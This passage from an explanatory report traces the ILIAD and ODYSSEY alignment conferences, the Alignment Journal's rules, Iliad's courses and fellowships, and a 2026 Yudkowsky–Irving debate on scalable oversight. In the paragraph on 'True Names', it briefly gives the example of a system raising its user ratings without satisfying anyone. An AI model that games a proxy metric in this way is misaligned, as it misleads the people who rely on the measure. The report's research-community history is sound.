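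The Alignment Journal's other rules are stricter than those of the *Proceedings*. Authors must post a preprint but cannot publish the same work in another journal or conference, apart from substantial expansions of earlier papers. A paper must be correct, offer insight into intelligent systems and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The paper's main claim must remain significant without any particular model or dataset. Editors welcome failed attempts and impossibility proofs but reject surveys without deep synthesis, so a taxonomy like Hallgren's would need to do more than collect definitions.

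In late October 2026 the Alignment Journal homepage listed four manuscripts under review. One takes a proof that capable agents must contain a model of their environment and extends it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. The four manuscripts needed nine reviewers in total and had three.

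## How did ODYSSEY differ from the 2024 conference, and what followed?

The clearest change from the first conference to the second was in peer review; the two were otherwise similar. *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2024), posted on 5 June 2024, invited researchers to the first conference, a gathering of more than 100 people at Lighthaven. Nora Ammann had co-founded PIBBSS, the fellowship whose parent organisation is now the legal home of the Alignment Journal. Researchers had less than four weeks to apply, compared with more than eight for ODYSSEY. One of the organisers told a disappointed applicant in the comments that they had still received many more applications than they had places.

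About 120 people attended the 2024 conference, according to Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel. The organisers advertised five days, but the dates covered seven, from Wednesday 28 August to Tuesday 3 September. A free weekend would explain the difference. ODYSSEY ran from Monday to Friday.

The goal stated in *Announcing ILIAD* was to find the "True Names" of AI alignment. On LessWrong, a True Name is a mathematical definition that captures a concept so exactly that it still holds when a powerful system optimises for it. User ratings, for example, are not the True Name of user satisfaction, because a system can raise its ratings without satisfying anyone. The organisers did not expect one school of thought to supply all the definitions. They called the theme "ecumenical" and planned five optional tracks.

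Four of the tracks covered research areas. Riechers was to lead computational mechanics, Hoogland singular learning theory, and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind causal incentives. The announced leader for agent foundations was "Daniel Hermann", very probably a misspelling of Daniel Alexander Herrmann, who later reviewed Demski's paper for the *Proceedings*. Wentworth was to lead the fifth track, "How It All Fits Together", on where the field had come from and where it was going. Participants could also lead their own sessions, as at ODYSSEY, and the organisers promised plenty of organised sessions for anyone who found that much freedom daunting.

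They named eleven confirmed speakers: Riechers, Hoogland, Everitt, Wentworth, Murfet, Shai, Bushnaq, Garrabrant, Crutchfield, Vanessa Kosoy and Fernando Rosas. Kosoy works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, and Rosas studies complex systems.

### What participants thought of the first conference

The most prominent praise for ILIAD 2024 came from Wentworth (2024), one of its track leaders, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, which attacked the rest of the field. Wentworth compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In Wentworth's view, they choose problems they can make progress on, even when solving them would do little to make powerful AI safe.

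Wentworth blamed this partly on selection. Newcomers who take on a hard problem correctly conclude that they are getting nowhere and leave for other work. Those who pick easier problems produce modest results and keep their funding, so over time they fill the field. Wentworth also thought that many researchers glimpse the hard problem, see no way to start, and turn to something easier without noticing.

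He considered the ILIAD participants an exception. Most of them saw ways to approach the hard problems, and many were making progress. He thought this was because they had roughly the technical ability of a physicist with a doctorate, which the field's usual recruits, undergraduates from effective altruism clubs, lacked. He proposed recruiting physicists and giving them a community mostly separate from the existing field, and he saw the conference as a small step in that direction.

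Wentworth's post is only weak evidence about the conference. He had helped to lead it, and he described his impression of the people there without naming any result from it. He also took his main premise for granted, telling readers who doubted it to look for the arguments elsewhere. In a critical review below the post, a reader argued that much of what he called searching under the streetlight was sensibly prioritising problems that researchers can solve.

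The same reviewer noted that people involved in ILIAD were split over the post. Kosoy liked it, but Gietelink Oldenziel complained that Wentworth had not tried to understand the work he dismissed. Gietelink Oldenziel was flattered by the praise but did not want the conference drawn into a fight over mainstream research. He defended work on oversight and debate in particular, and feared that contempt for the mainstream would make theory harder to promote. Shai, another 2024 speaker, argued that people who reject the mainstream approach have to show that theirs works better.

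Some participants therefore saw the conference as a refuge from mainstream alignment research, while others saw it as a complement. The plans for ODYSSEY fit the second view better. Less than four months after the dispute, Gietelink Oldenziel co-signed an announcement that added debate and scalable oversight to the topics. The organisers did not say why they added them. Wentworth was again a confirmed attendee.

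### What changed in 2025

| | ILIAD 2024 | ODYSSEY |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 28 August–3 September 2024 | 25–29 August 2025 |
| Stated size | "100+" beforehand, about 120 afterwards | "100+" beforehand and afterwards |
| Format | Five tracks with named leaders, plus unconference sessions | Unconference; "multi-track" on the later homepage |
| Topics | SLT, agent foundations, causal incentives, computational mechanics | The same four, plus debate and scalable oversight |
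| Named people | 11 "confirmed speakers" | 16 "confirmed attendees" across two lists |
| Peer review | Papers published about eight months after the conference | First decisions planned before the conference |

Some of these differences may only be in wording. ILIAD announced no tracks or track leaders for 2025, but the homepage text preserved by Longterm Wiki calls ODYSSEY "multi-track", so the organisers may have kept tracks in some form. They may also have written "attendees" instead of "speakers" because anyone can speak at an unconference. Both topic lists ended with "and more", and a participant could have led a session on debate in 2024 even though it wasn't listed.

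The names also suggest continuity, since eight of the eleven speakers announced in 2024 appear on at least one of the ODYSSEY lists. The exceptions are Everitt, Kosoy and Rosas. Causal incentives remained a listed topic, but Everitt had led that track, so it is less certain that ODYSSEY had sessions on it. The eight people new to the lists include Hilton, Critch and Ngo from alignment research, and DeDeo and Polani from outside it.

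In 2024 the organisers relied on track leaders to shape part of the programme. For ODYSSEY, they promised talks for provisionally accepted papers. If they kept that promise, peer reviewers helped decide who spoke, and participants could discuss the papers while the authors were still revising them.

A closer comparison would need both timetables, but the organisers may never have published a full one for ODYSSEY. In 2026, Udell and colleagues still referred applicants to the 2024 schedule, although ODYSSEY was more recent.

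One participant, very probably Demski, wrote papers for both conferences and describes what changed between them in *Research Reflections*. The researcher recalls a decade in which collaborators in AI safety slowly drifted apart as each followed a personal sense of what was promising. In spring 2025 the trend seemed to reverse. At a meeting on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University, a conversation with Garrabrant gave the researcher the idea for the ODYSSEY paper, which unexpectedly ended up drawing on Garrabrant's mathematics and Critch's work on the boundaries of agents. The researcher thought the paper left much to be desired but improved on the one from 2024.

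Sam Eisenstat's ODYSSEY paper on the nature of concepts, *Condensation*, made a similar connection. *Research Reflections* describes its mathematics as a leap forward for Wentworth's programme on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. Eisenstat disagrees with Wentworth on some of the philosophy. Both ODYSSEY papers build on relations between random variables, and the researcher hoped to restate the results on agents in Eisenstat's terms. That might eventually help explain when it makes sense to treat something as an agent.

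An organiser replied that they had started ILIAD because they felt research directions had more in common than people assumed. The researcher's account partly supports this, but the researcher presents the convergence as a personal impression that colleagues may not share. The convergence also began at Carnegie Mellon, months before ODYSSEY. The conference's clearest contribution was to give two researchers a reason to write their ideas down.

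### Courses and fellowships

Iliad grew quickly after ODYSSEY. In an August 2026 hiring post, Iliad said it had started in May 2025 and had about 15 to 20 full-time staff. The organisers had therefore held one conference and announced the next before the organisation existed. Iliad was about two months old when Open Philanthropy published the grant to Epistea. This makes it more likely that Epistea received the money because Iliad was not yet ready to receive it, although an organisation can start work before or after it becomes a legal entity.

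Its first training programme was a research residency with PIBBSS. Applications closed on 2 November 2025, about nine weeks after ODYSSEY. According to *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, an AI-written listing, the residency was to last six weeks, in London or remotely, with stipends of $6,000 to $15,000. It was for researchers in mathematics, physics and related fields who had a doctorate, were working on one or had equivalent experience. They are similar to the people Wentworth had wanted to recruit. Mentors would help them develop a research proposal, and the programme would help them find philanthropic funding for it.

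In early 2026 Udell and colleagues replaced the residency with two programmes. The Iliad Intensive is a full-time course on alignment theory that lasts about a month, and the Iliad Fellowship supports three months of mentored research. The Intensive covers many of the conferences' topics, including learning theory, agent foundations, debate and scalable oversight. Applicants need strong mathematics but not a doctorate.

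The first Intensive had about 16 participants in London in April 2026, and the second had about 15 in June. The organisers had planned the August course for London too, but moved it to Lighthaven and shortened it to three weeks so it could directly follow the 2026 conference. About 37 people took part, and each could receive up to $5,000 for travel and housing, according to Udell and colleagues. If all 37 received the full amount, the allowances alone came to $185,000, more than half of the known grants for ODYSSEY.

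Applications per course rose tenfold between April and September. Iliad scheduled one course a month from September to November and hoped to run two a month in 2027, one in London and one in the San Francisco Bay Area, if it had enough money and applicants. These figures come from a staff recruitment post by the director of education, who also says that staff finished almost none of the first course's modules more than two days before teaching them, and calls Iliad "a chaotic place" where priorities change rapidly. More applicants let Iliad choose stronger participants, but the figures do not measure whether those participants go on to do useful research.

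Gietelink Oldenziel, by then Iliad's executive director, announced three additional Fellowship cohorts to start before the end of the year, arguing that little time remained to bring people into the field. He also thought it plausible that companies would build superintelligence by Christmas if they kept racing. If they did, a fellow who started in the autumn would have almost no time to use the training. The programmes make more sense if progress is slower, or if new researchers can contribute within weeks.

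The new programmes followed soon after ODYSSEY, but Udell and colleagues trace the Intensive and the Fellowship only to the residency. The director of education credits the Intensive's curriculum, written by about 15 specialists, to a network that Gietelink Oldenziel had built over years. The conferences probably helped him build it, but he could have met many of the same people elsewhere. Some of the contacts behind the new programmes clearly predate ODYSSEY. Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, had announced the first conference with Gietelink Oldenziel, and several leading researchers had agreed to speak there.

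### The third conference

Udell and colleagues announced the third conference, ILIAD III: AENEID, for 3–7 August 2026 at Lighthaven. They planned for 150 to 200 participants, clearly more than at the earlier conferences, though the general description further down the announcement still gave the figure as "100+". Admission was again free, participants would lead the sessions as before, and the topics were those listed for ODYSSEY. The announcement contained no call for papers. By 2026 the organisers were focusing on the Alignment Journal.

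The conference went ahead in August. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), posted on LessWrong in November, gives the text of a 90-minute debate between Yudkowsky and Irving at the conference and links to the recording. Irving had co-invented debate as a method of supervising AI systems and was now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation. A topic the organisers first listed in 2025 thus had a long session with two prominent speakers a year later.

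Yudkowsky and Irving began by looking for their disagreements. They took turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky first claimed that existing human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superintelligent AI, and Irving raised his hand high. They then discussed how Resolution's work was supposed to help, before examining scalable oversight in depth.
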